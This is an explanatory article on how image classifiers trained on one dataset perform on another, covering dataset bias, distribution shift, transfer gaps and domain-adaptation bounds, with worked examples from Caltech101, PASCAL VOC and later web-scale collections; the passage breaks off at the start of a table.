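# Classifiers tested across datasets, and what the results show about reliance on dataset quirks

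## Image collections and the ways they differ

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it a label, such as "car" or "not a car". A learning algorithm works out the rule for doing this from a training set of pictures that people have labelled, and researchers then score the classifier on a test set of labelled pictures that were not used in training. In most published work, both sets come from the same collection. In cross-dataset evaluation, researchers train on one collection and test on another that shares some of its classes. Scores usually fall, sometimes by a lot. The classifier may have come to depend on quirks of its training collection, which are regularities that are not part of the task, such as cars always appearing from the side. Alternatively, the second collection may be harder, or its makers may have defined "car" differently. These experiments are difficult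 to interpret mainly because it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

A test score applies beyond the test set only on the assumption that the training and test pictures come from one probability distribution. The score is then a fair estimate for new pictures from that distribution, but not necessarily for pictures from another. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume from Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, covers what happens when the assumption fails. Its opening example is a spam filter that took a few years to build, during which the spam may have changed. With image collections the usual cause is source shift, which means that the training and test data were gathered by different people, in different places or by different procedures.

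### Average precision

Many older cross-dataset results are given as average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not.

A classifier ranks five test images, two of which contain a car, by its confidence that each contains one. A car comes first, an image without a car second, the other car third, and the remaining two images last. Precision at any point in the list is the share of images so far that contain a car, and recall is the share of all the cars found so far. At the first image, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2; at the third, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Average precision (AP) is the mean of these two precisions, 0.83, which is reported as 83. The PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition in object recognition, calculated AP slightly differently in 2007, as Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues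 explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. Its method takes eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, finds the best precision at each level or any higher one, and averages the eleven results. In the example, the six levels up to 0.5 get a precision of 1 and the other five get 2/3, which gives an AP of 84.8. Under both methods, a high score requires good precision at every level of recall, so a classifier that finds only side views of cars will score badly, however confident it is about them.

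The chance level of AP depends on the proportion of positives. If a classifier ranks a long list at random, positives will make up about the same share at any depth as in the whole list, so chance AP roughly equals that share. It is much higher in a list of five, where one lucky placing has a large effect. In the VOC 2007 test set, 2,007 of the 4,952 images contain a person and 259 contain a train. Everingham and colleagues give the chance AP as 43.4 for people and 5.8 for trains. An AP of 45 is therefore close to guessing for people but far above it for trains, and AP figures from two collections are hard to compare without knowing the share of positives in each. Plain accuracy would be even worse, because a program that always answered "no train" would be right on about 95% of those images.

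### How the collections came about

Caltech101 was first used to test a method that learns a class from between one and fifteen examples. Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona, in *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples*, describe choosing the 101 classes by flipping through the Webster Collegiate Dictionary and picking entries that had a drawing. They collected the pictures from Google Image Search, and two graduate students removed those that didn't fit their class, such as a zebra-patterned shirt under "zebra". To suit the algorithm, Fei-Fei and colleagues then flipped motorbikes, airplanes and cannons to face the same way, scaled every image to around 300 pixels wide, and rotated classes with a strong vertical structure. The rotation was needed because their model ordered the parts of an object from left to right and handled upright objects poorly. Li, Andreetto and Ranzato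 (2022), in *Caltech 101*, the university's catalogue entry for the collection, give about 40 to 800 images per class, with about 50 in most, though Caltech's entry for the larger successor, Caltech-256, puts the smallest class of the original at 31.

*Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, a 2006 critique by Ponce, Berg and colleagues, shows the result of shrinking all the images of a class to one size and averaging them pixel by pixel. If the objects varied freely in position and pose, the average would be a grey-brown blur. For many Caltech101 classes, a person can still recognise the object in the average because it sits in the centre, in a stock pose, with little behind it. The same exercise on the 2006 edition of PASCAL VOC leaves the classes barely visible. The paper also cites a crude baseline that only compares shrunken greyscale images with one another. It classified 16% of Caltech101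 images correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 101 classes and 17% for the first published method.

The organisers of PASCAL VOC wanted a collection that did not favour particular positions or good lighting. For the 2007 edition they downloaded 500,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using deliberately loose keywords. The list for "car" included "street", "village" and "shopping", so that many cars would appear as part of a scene rather than as its subject. Annotators gathered in Leeds for what Everingham and colleagues call an annotation party, where they followed written guidelines and drew a box around every instance of 20 classes, among them car, person, dog, sofa and potted plant. An organiser then checked each annotation. The resulting collection has 9,963 images with 24,640 objects, about two and a half per image. An image counts as a positive example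 for every class that appears in it. The people shown include horse riders and bus passengers, whereas earlier collections mostly showed people as pedestrians.

VOC also has quirks. Flickr returned recent pictures first, and the images were downloaded in January 2007, so Christmas trees are overrepresented. Sheep and some other classes were scarce, so towards the end the annotators discarded every image that contained none of them. The class frequencies therefore do not match those of Flickr, let alone those of the world.

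Four other collections come up repeatedly. ImageNet is a very large set of web images that paid online workers helped to label. LabelMe grew out of an MIT web tool that lets volunteers outline whatever objects they like, so an image without a "car" label may still contain a car. SUN09 consists of web images of whole scenes. MSRC contains photographs of particular kinds of object, taken by staff at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. The objects tend to be large, well lit and central.

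### Four sources of bias

Each of these collections was partly a reaction against the faults of its predecessors, but Torralba and Efros complain in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that the new ones had much the same faults in a different form. They could not measure each collection against the visual world itself, because any sample of that world would be another dataset with its own biases. So they compared the collections with one another and named four causes of the poor transfer they found.

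Selection bias is a preference for certain kinds of image, such as street scenes, nature scenes, or whatever a search engine returns for a keyword. VOC's surplus of Christmas trees is a small example. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle of the frame. Torralba and Efros noticed that almost all the mugs in an image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. If the photographers behind two collections had the same habits, capture bias may do little harm to transfer between them, so a cross-dataset test can miss it.

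Category or label bias arises because the boundaries between classes are vague. One annotator writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". Written rules help within a collection but can make it differ more from other collections. The 2011 VOC rules, which Hays reproduces for students in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, count vans as cars but not lorries, tractors or emergency vehicles, and include toy cars if they look just like real ones. They also exclude stools from the chair class. These decisions are defensible, but another team could easily have made different ones.

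The last of the four differences is in the negative set, the pictures a collection uses as examples of what is not a car or not a boat. Nearly every photograph of a boat has water in it. Unless the negatives include plenty of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, an algorithm can score well on the collection's own test set by detecting water instead of boats. Torralba and Efros thought this difference was the most neglected of the four, and tested it separately by mixing in negatives from other collections.

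"Dataset bias" in this sense is different from social bias, in which a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Most public argument about biased data concerns social bias. The two can overlap, for instance when a collection has few photographs from poor countries. But a collection in which most mugs have their handles on the right has a dataset bias that harms nobody, and a collection could represent a society accurately and still pass on its prejudices.

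### Which part of the distribution changes

The four sources describe how differences arise. For working out what they do to a classifier, a second vocabulary is more useful. Write X for a picture and Y for its label. A collection is a sample from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of each combination of picture and label, and which one can split in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

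Here P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the picture, and P(X|Y) is the probability of a picture given the label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used the same term for different concepts and also gave single concepts several names. They proposed definitions based on which probability distribution changes.

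In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. For example, one collection has more side views of cars and the other more front views, but the same picture would get the same label in both. In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Cars are more common in one collection, but they look the same in both, as do the pictures without cars. In the usual form of concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. Label-rule mismatch is a concept shift of this kind, since the same photograph of a lorry is labelled "car" in one collection but not in the other.

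Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift for problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. Photographs don't fit neatly into either group. When an annotator looks at a picture and decides what is in it, the problem seems to belong to the first. Caltech101 looks more like the second, because its makers started with a word and then searched for pictures. In practice people apply both terms to images, which does little harm as long as they remember that the terms describe idealised cases.

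A lower score has different implications for the classifier in each case. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, argues that covariate shift alone should not affect a model that has P(Y|X) right. If a smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk of lung cancer for someone with given habits stays the same. Covariate shift lowers performance when the model is right only locally, like a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve. A car classifier that relies on the outline of a car seen from the side has this problem. A fall in its score under pure covariate shift would be evidence of a poor rule, though the fault may lie as much with the training pictures as with the algorithm.

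Label shift is less serious. Suppose a blurred shape appears in 2% of pictures with a car and 1% of pictures without. If half of all pictures contain a car, the odds are two to one that a picture with the shape contains one. If only one picture in seven contains a car, the odds are three to one against. Cars look the same in both cases, and a good ranking of the pictures is still good, but AP will fall because more negatives are ranked among the positives. No improvement in the algorithm can fix label-rule mismatch without information about the new rule. Torralba and Efros give the example of a collection that defines a car as the rear view of a racing car. No sensible algorithm trained on it would call the side view of a family sedan a car. One could also describe that collection as using the ordinary definition of a car with a very narrow choice of pictures, which would make the problem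 covariate shift. The training data alone cannot show which description is right.

Storkey adds another type, source component shift, which fits image collections fairly well and which Storkey suspects may be the most common of all. The data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions of the sources change between training and test. For example, the 2006 edition of VOC mixed Flickr images with personal photographs and pictures from Microsoft Research Cambridge, while the 2007 edition used Flickr alone. Changing the mix can change everything at once. If cars appear in half the images from a source of posed photographs and in 15% of those from a source of street snapshots, a collection that is four-fifths posed has cars in 43% of its images. Reversing the proportions lowers the figure to 22% and also changes the typical view and background. P(Y|X) can change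 too, for pictures that might have come from either source. Storkey notes that this is less of a concern when the source can be identified from the picture, since the sources then hardly overlap. Going from Caltech101 to VOC is the extreme case, because the share of one source drops from 100% to zero and the training data contain nothing from the other.

That pair of collections shows how rarely the pure cases occur. The Caltech101 column below follows the original experiments, which set 50 pictures of a class against 50 assorted web images.

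| | Caltech101 | PASCAL VOC 2007 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical picture | One centred object, stock pose, little background | Several objects of any size, often partly hidden | P(X), as in covariate shift |
| Share of positives | Half, for most classes | 721 of 4,952 test images for "car" | P(Y), as in label shift |
| Meaning of a label | One class per image, after two students removed misfits | Every one of 20 classes present, under written rules | P(Y given X), label-rule mismatch |
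| Negatives | Junk images from the web | Flickr scenes with some other VOC class in them | P(X given "not this class") |

A photograph of a rider on a motorbike would be labelled only "motorbike" in Caltech101, but in VOC it is a positive example of both "motorbike" and "person". In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) attribute part of classifiers' low scores on VOC, even after training on it, to such overlaps. They also relate types of dataset bias to types of distribution shift, with capture bias altering P(X) and label bias and negative-set bias altering the conditional distribution. The claim about negative-set bias is debatable, because if both collections would label any given picture the same way, unfamiliar negatives represent a shift in P(X).

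Moreno-Torres and colleagues recognised cases where both factors change together, but set them aside because they considered them rarer than the others and, for the time being, impossible to solve. Such cases are common when comparing image collections, and the practical course is to hold fixed whatever one can. The share of positives is easy to hold fixed. Torralba and Efros tested their whole-image classifiers on 50 pictures with the object and 1,000 without from each collection, which keeps chance AP near 5 throughout. They could not control the labelling rules or the difficulty of the pictures.

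## Training on one collection and testing on another

In 2006 Ponce and colleagues warned that a high score on Caltech101 might not predict performance on other pictures. An algorithm could rely on the object nearly always being in the middle of the frame at a standard size, and would then fail on pictures where it was not. The pictures were also too easy to show the advantage of better algorithms, such as those that could handle objects of any size, so a rising score was weak evidence of progress. The best recognition rate rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006, and the three leading methods modelled object classes in completely different ways. Ponce and colleagues also pointed out that researchers had had plenty of time to tune their parameters to a public collection, and suggested that Caltech101 might be nearing the end of its "useful shelf life".

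The first PASCAL VOC competition, held in 2005, provided some direct evidence of how classifiers perform on pictures from new sources. It had two test sets. For the first, the organisers pooled pictures from existing collections, including Caltech's, and split them at random into training and test sets. For the second, they gathered new pictures from Google's image search, local photographs and other sources, and deliberately made the set harder. Twelve teams entered, and performance was worse on the second set. Because the organisers changed both the sources and the difficulty, the result alone does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

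In a study summarised by Ponce and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on backgrounds alone, discarding every image feature that fell inside the object. On the random split, the background was often enough to identify the object. On the new pictures it was much less useful, and for bicycles it was close to useless. Classifiers trained on varied backgrounds, even randomly shuffled ones, performed better when the background changed than classifiers trained on plain ones. Ponce and colleagues therefore advised training on the hardest collection available when the test pictures will be different. In 2007, the makers of Caltech-256 also warned that an algorithm might learn a collection's characteristic image size instead of its objects, as Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo recall in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis* (2014).

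### Six collections and two objects

By 2011 researchers had many collections to choose from, but almost nobody trained on one and tested on another. Torralba and Efros saw this as a warning sign. They chose six collections in active use (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech101 and MSRC) and two objects that all six contained, "car" and "person". Because the collections mark objects with boxes, Torralba and Efros could test both classification and detection. In classification, the program ranks whole pictures by how likely they are to contain the object. In detection, it ranks boxes within pictures.

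Torralba and Efros used two methods that were standard at the time. For classification, they used a bag-of-words method, which counts how often each of a set of small visual patterns occurs in a picture, regardless of where. For detection, they used Dalal and Triggs's detector, which describes a box by the directions of the edges in it. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary best separating positive from negative examples, then does the ranking.

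Torralba and Efros trained each classifier on 500 pictures with the object and 2,000 without, and each detector on 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The smaller collections did not have enough examples for larger training sets. The detection test had 10 positives and 20,000 negatives, so chance AP is 0.05%, compared with about 5% in classification. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results but reported no margins of error, so differences of a point or two are not worth interpreting.

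These are their AP scores for classifying cars. Each row is a training collection and each column a test collection.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech101 | MSRC | Mean of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | **34.0** | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
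| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | **68.4** | 26.8 |
| Mean of others | 10.6 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 | |

The bold diagonal shows the results for classifiers tested on the same collection they were trained on. Each row follows one classifier across the tests. The ImageNet and PASCAL classifiers do best on other collections, averaging 34.4 and 32.6. Each column keeps the test pictures fixed and changes only the training collection, so its average indicates how easy those pictures are for classifiers trained on other collections. Caltech101 is the easiest and SUN09 by far the hardest. The row averages are not quite comparable, because each leaves out a different test. The Caltech101 classifier's average, for instance, leaves out the easiest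 one.

Across all six collections, AP for cars averages 53.4 when training and testing use the same collection and 27.5 when they use different ones, a drop of 48%. Torralba and Efros remarked that a drop this large would turn a winning entry in the PASCAL competition into one of the worst.

### How much of the drop is a harder test

The Caltech101 classifier scores 96.9 on Caltech101 and 19.5 on PASCAL. Its headline drop, the score on its own collection minus the score on the other, is 77.4 points. But a native PASCAL classifier, built by the same method from the same number of pictures, only reaches 35.2. The difference between the native classifier and the visitor on the same test is the transfer gap, and the headline drop can be written as

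96.9 − 19.5 = (96.9 − 35.2) + (35.2 − 19.5) = 61.7 + 15.7

By this reasoning, 61.7 of the 77.4 points lost reflect a harder test, and the other 15.7 are the transfer gap. In car detection, the detector trained on Caltech101 falls from 100 on Caltech101 to 11.0 on PASCAL, where the detector trained on PASCAL scores 62.1. Of that 89.0-point drop, 37.9 points reflect the harder test and 51.1 are the transfer gap. The transfer gap is about a fifth of the drop in the first task and more than half in detection, although both tasks use the same object and the same two collections.

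Part of the contrast arises because the classifier trained on PASCAL does poorly even on PASCAL. It scores 35.2, and chance is near 5, so a classifier trained on another dataset can do only about 30 points worse before it reaches chance. The Caltech101 classifier loses half of those points. In detection, a classifier trained on another dataset has 62 points to lose and loses more than four-fifths of them. A small transfer gap may therefore mean only that no classifier does well on the test.

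The two measures can differ widely in other cells. On LabelMe, the Caltech101 classifier scores 31.1 and the native one 34.0, so the headline drop is 65.8 but the transfer gap is 2.9. On PASCAL, the ImageNet classifier scores slightly higher than the native one. Torralba and Efros concluded that Caltech101 showed virtually no generalisation and should have been retired long ago. That conclusion is too strong for whole-picture classification but fair for detection, where the Caltech101 car detector scores 18.8 on LabelMe and the native one scores 67.6.

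The split also depends on the order of subtraction. The 61.7 points compare two different classifiers, each tested on the collection it was trained on, and quirks may account for much of the Caltech101 score of 96.9. A classifier that has learned that cars appear from the side, for example, scores higher on Caltech101 as a result. One could instead measure difficulty with a single classifier. The PASCAL classifier scores 44.2 on Caltech101 and 35.2 on PASCAL, so for this classifier the PASCAL test is only 9.0 points harder. The other 68.4 points of the drop then come from the advantage, on each test, of the classifier trained on that collection over the one trained on the other, which is 52.7 points on Caltech101 and 15.7 on PASCAL. Averaging over the four classifiers trained on neither collection would give a third answer.

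| Classifier used to measure difficulty | Classification: harder test | Classification: remainder | Detection: harder test | Detection: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The native one on each test | 61.7 | 15.7 | 37.9 | 51.1 |
| The PASCAL one on both tests | 9.0 | 68.4 | −7.9 | 96.9 |
| Mean of the four trained on neither | 14.8 | 62.6 | 18.2 | 70.8 |

The negative figure arises because the PASCAL car detector does worse on Caltech101 than at home, even though Caltech101 is supposed to be easy.

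The transfer gap of 15.7 estimates what native training data would be worth to someone who has to classify PASCAL pictures. The lower rows are better for judging how far the Caltech101 score overstates the classifier's ability, and they suggest that the test's difficulty explains much less than 61.7 points. The 15.7 reflects more than reliance on quirks, because the native classifier also learned from PASCAL's labelling rules and negatives, and would have an advantage even if the datasets differed only in those.

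A later matrix avoids the problem of negatives because every picture belongs to one of five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. *Scatter Component Analysis* (2015) gives accuracies on these classes for VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, using a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training picture. When trained on Caltech101, it gets 99.53% right on Caltech101 and 53.70% on VOC, where the classifier trained on VOC gets 72.46%. The drop of 45.83 points divides into 27.07 for the harder test and 18.76 for the transfer gap. The VOC classifier gets 89.17% on Caltech101, so by that classifier alone, the harder test accounts for 16.71 points. The two estimates of difficulty are closer together than in the 2011 data, but the split still depends on which classifier is used to measure difficulty.

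These four collections are still used to benchmark methods meant to transfer across datasets. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) describes a method that trains on one collection at a time. It raises average accuracy from 63.82% to 73.37%, with a gain of 21.62 points when the training set is Caltech101. According to the paper, the shift among the four comes mainly from differences in backgrounds and viewpoints.

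### Negative drops

Torralba and Efros summarised each row by its percent drop, which is the native score minus the mean of the others, divided by the native score. For cars, the drop ranges from 7% for PASCAL to 73% for Caltech101. Oddly, for classifying people it is −31% for PASCAL and −63% for ImageNet, meaning that these classifiers scored higher on average on the other datasets than on their own.

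The ImageNet person classifier scores 20.7 on ImageNet. It scores 76.7 on Caltech101 and 61.0 on MSRC, which both have large, central objects, but only 8.9 on SUN09, 11.1 on LabelMe and 11.8 on PASCAL. The two easy collections raise its average across these five to 33.9. On the three harder ones it averages 10.6, about half its ImageNet score. Even on the easy collections it scores well below the classifiers trained on them, which reach 99.6 on Caltech101 and 78.4 on MSRC. Both the ImageNet and the PASCAL person classifiers score lower on each of the other five collections than the classifier trained on that collection. A negative percent drop therefore indicates that a classifier's own collection is hard to test on, and doesn't show whether the classifier relies on that collection's quirks. PASCAL's small drop of 7% for cars may have the same explanation, since its car classifier scores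 only 35.2 on PASCAL.

### What a training picture is worth elsewhere

Torralba and Efros also expressed poor transfer as an exchange rate. They plotted car-detection AP against the number of training examples, once with native examples and once with examples from another collection. The curve for the other collection is usually lower, so it takes more of its examples to reach the same AP. Write AP(LabelMe→PASCAL, n) for the score on PASCAL after training on n LabelMe cars. The value α of a LabelMe car on the PASCAL test is the number for which

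AP(PASCAL→PASCAL, n) = AP(LabelMe→PASCAL, n/α)

On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to sliding one curve sideways until it lies on the other. For training on LabelMe cars and testing on PASCAL, α was 0.26, so it takes nearly four LabelMe cars to match one PASCAL car.

Their example starts with the 1,250 training cars in PASCAL VOC 2007. Detection improves slowly with more data, and they estimate that a modest improvement, perhaps 10% in AP, would take ten times as many cars. That would be 12,500 PASCAL cars or, if each LabelMe car is worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, about 48,000 LabelMe cars, which they round to 50,000.

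Some values are much higher. A SUN09 car is worth 0.91 of a native car on LabelMe's test, though a LabelMe car is worth only 0.41 on SUN09's. A PASCAL car is worth 0.88 on ImageNet's test. A Caltech101 car is worth nothing on PASCAL's test, meaning that no number of them would match the native cars, and no other collection's cars are worth anything on Caltech101's. Every value between two different collections is below 1. Torralba and Efros noted that no theory requires this and attributed it to the collections' strong biases.

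The exchange rate is useful because it is in units that someone with a labelling budget can work with. But it assumes that the two curves keep the same shape over a long range, and the estimate of 50,000 cars depends heavily on that assumption. Like the transfer gap, it combines the effects of unfamiliar views, different labelling rules and different negatives.

### Early deep features

After 2012, features that neural networks had learned from millions of pictures replaced hand-designed ones in much of the field, and some papers implied that the learned features had solved or nearly solved the transfer problem. Tommasi and colleagues tested this in 2015 using DeCAF features, which are the values of the 4,096 units in one of the last hidden layers of a trained network when it processes a picture. They compared these with a bag-of-words description that used 1,000 visual patterns.

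Their four collections were VOC 2007, the scene collection SUN, a set of Microsoft Research Cambridge photographs called MSRCORID, and ETH80, a set of toys photographed from many angles against a blue background. For "car", they used 50 positives and 1,000 negatives in both training and testing. For "cow", which was scarcer, they had 30 positives for training and 18 for testing. They averaged the results over ten random selections. The DeCAF scores below are for the network's seventh layer.

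| Object | Trained on | Tested on | Bag-of-words AP | DeCAF AP | Native DeCAF AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ETH80 | MSRCORID | about 25 | 90.9 | 99.7 |
| Car | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 9.7 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Car | MSRCORID | VOC 2007 | 17.4 | 43.6 | 14.5 |
| Cow | ETH80 | MSRCORID | 2.0 | 5.3 | 97.7 |
| Cow | MSRCORID | ETH80 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 90.1 |
| Cow | MSRCORID | VOC 2007 | 8.6 | 14.1 | 46.6 |

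The new features nearly closed the gap between toys and photographs for cars, but not for cows. A classifier trained on toy cows scored 5.3 on photographs of cows, where chance is just under 2 and the native classifier scored 97.7. Tommasi and colleagues attributed the low score to cows being living, non-rigid things that vary more in appearance than cars, though they also found that unfamiliar negatives accounted for part of the loss. They concluded that richer features help with some classes but can make results worse for others, because the features also pick up more detail specific to one collection.

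A native classifier shows how hard a test is only if its own training pictures are good enough to learn from, which is a problem for the VOC result on cars. The native classifier scored 14.5, a third of the MSRCORID classifier's score on the same pictures, so the transfer gap is −29.1. With features from the sixth layer, the native score rises to 25.2, still well below the MSRCORID classifier's 41.6. Tommasi and colleagues blame VOC's overlapping labels, which confuse both training and testing.

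They also proposed a replacement for percent drop. A 75% drop from an AP of 100 is a different matter from a 75% drop from 25, and percent drop treats them alike. Their cross-dataset measure, CD, uses the plain difference instead:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean others)/100))

The two 75% drops then get values of 0.68 and 0.55. Tommasi and colleagues describe CD as running from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 indicating bias and values near 1 indicating severe bias. But AP differences lie between −100 and 100, so the formula as printed can only give values from 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, to 1/(1 + 1/e), or 0.73. The 0.70 they report for ETH80 cows is therefore close to the maximum, although it looks moderate on a scale that ends at 1. Within this range CD is also almost a linear function of the AP difference, so it adds little information to the difference itself. And because CD is calculated from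 the drop in AP, it cannot distinguish a harder test from poor transfer.

### Web-scale collections

Researchers now train large vision models on collections of millions or billions of pictures, which often have no shared set of labels. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, compared six of them: YFCC, from Flickr; CC, from the wider internet; DataComp and LAION, both from the web archive Common Crawl; WIT, from Wikipedia; and ImageNet. Because the collections have no common classes, Liu and He used a self-supervised task, which needs no labels. In their main version, MoCo v3, a network is given two randomly altered copies of each picture and learns to match them among copies of other pictures. The score is a loss, so lower is better. The table shows by what percentage each network's loss on a collection exceeds that of the network trained on that collection.

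| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **0** | 25 | 51 | 20 | 55 | 16 |
| CC | 12 | **0** | 6 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| DataComp | 26 | 8 | **0** | 24 | 1 | 16 |
| WIT | 12 | 17 | 26 | **0** | 29 | 15 |
| LAION | 32 | 8 | 1 | 28 | **0** | 20 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 18 | 15 | 24 | 26 | **0** |
| Combined | 10 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The native network has the lowest loss in every column. The six native losses all lie between 1.742 and 1.779, so the tests are about equally hard for native networks, and almost all of a network's rise in loss on another collection is transfer gap. This makes the results easier to interpret than those for Caltech101 and PASCAL. The gaps vary widely. A network trained on YFCC has a loss on LAION 55% higher than the native network's, while LAION and DataComp, which come from the same source and were filtered in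 similar ways, are nearly interchangeable.

For the "combined" row, Liu and He trained a network on the same total number of pictures, with a sixth drawn from each collection. This network has the lowest average loss, 1.871, compared with 1.912 for CC, the best single collection. It still does worse than the native network on every collection. Because it has seen pictures from all six sources, its average does not show how well it would do on a seventh.

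It is unclear how much these gaps matter for recognising objects, because a matching loss is not an error rate. The size of the gaps also depends on the task. Liu and He repeated the experiment with masked autoencoding, in which a network fills in hidden parts of a picture. The native network still had the lowest loss in each column, tying with others on DataComp, but the largest gap was about 6%.

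Newer cross-dataset tests of other visual tasks also show gaps in performance. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) studies models that predict where people look in a picture, a task with no class names for datasets to define differently. Models trained on one of its five collections and tested on another had over 40% less information gain, the paper's measure of how well a model predicts gaze, than models trained on all five.

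Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same detector separately on two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Objects365, and two of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. According to the headings of their results matrix, the best detector on each collection is the one trained on it. The Cityscapes detector scores 40.2 on Cityscapes but 2.5 on BDD100K, while the BDD100K detector scores 29.8 on BDD100K and 27.5 on Cityscapes. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so the result fits the 2006 advice to train on the harder collection. The paper's text contradicts the headings by describing the rows of the matrix as the training sets. The headings are more believable, because if the rows were the training sets, the COCO detector would beat the Objects365 detector on Objects365 by 28.6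 to 19.8.

The gaps in this matrix are approximate, because a detector trained on another collection is scored only on the classes the two collections share, while a detector trained on the test collection is scored on all of its classes. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a more lenient scoring rule, which converts each predicted label to the test collection's label closest in meaning. This raised the scores of detectors trained on other collections by 1.2 to 3.6 points, which leaves most of the larger gaps in place.

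## Separating source differences from label and task mismatch

Suppose a car classifier gets 10% of the pictures wrong on its own collection and 28% wrong on another. The new pictures may show cars from angles that were rare in training, or a fifth of them may show vans, which the first collection counts as cars and the second does not. With the vans, the classifier would get every van wrong and, as before, 10% of the other pictures, for a total of 28%. Both explanations fit the error rate, and testing on more pictures from the same two collections would only measure it more precisely. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The transfer gap also mixes the two causes, because a native classifier learns that vans don't count as cars.

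### A bound on the error in a new collection

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves. They describe each collection by a distribution of inputs and a rule for labelling them. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a classifier h on the source, where it was trained, and ε_T(h) for its error rate on the target, where it is tested. Apart from a correction for estimating from finite samples, the bound is

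ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the source and target inputs are distributed. Any two classifiers of the kind being trained disagree on some fraction of source pictures and some fraction of target pictures, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all such pairs. Estimating d requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve.

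To prove the bound, let h* be that best joint classifier. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so this rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, so adding these up gives the bound.

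Conflicts between labels can raise λ. If 20% of the pictures in both collections show vans, the vans look the same, and only one collection counts them as cars, then every classifier must get each van wrong in one collection or the other, and λ is at least 0.2. But λ also grows when the classifiers are too simple to fit both collections, even if the labels agree. It can also be small when the labels conflict. If the vans in one collection appear against white backgrounds and those in the other appear in streets, a flexible classifier could use the background to follow both labeling rules without error. A classifier trained only on the first collection would see no examples of the second rule. In that case, the large divergence indicates the problem, rather than λ.

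Ben-David and colleagues also give a version of the bound with a separate term for the average difference between the two labelling rules. They expect this difference to be small in practice. That version needs a stricter measure of divergence, which cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples.

The bound is of limited use for diagnosing an observed drop. Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the target, and the bound is often too loose to rule anything out. One can estimate a simpler quantity related to d by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart, adding its error rates on each, subtracting the sum from 1 and doubling the result. If the classifier misplaces 10% of the pictures from each collection, the estimate is 1.6. For most kinds of classifier, d is at least as large as this estimate, so the bound on the error rate is 80% or more even before λ is added, and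 the real error could be anywhere below it.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from a drop that someone has already measured and divide it up. Their method needs some labelled data from the target, though not enough to train a new classifier. Call the training distribution P and the target distribution Q. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the classifier's expected error under P's labels and R_Q(x) its expected error under Q's labels. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both collections, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S with density proportional to

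p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high where both collections have many inputs and zero where either has none. Writing E_S for an average over S, and likewise for P and Q, the rise in error is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The calculation moves from P to Q in three steps, each changing only the inputs or only the labels. An invented example with three kinds of picture illustrates the steps.

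| Kind of picture | Share of training collection | Share of test collection | Share of S | Error under training labels | Error under test labels |
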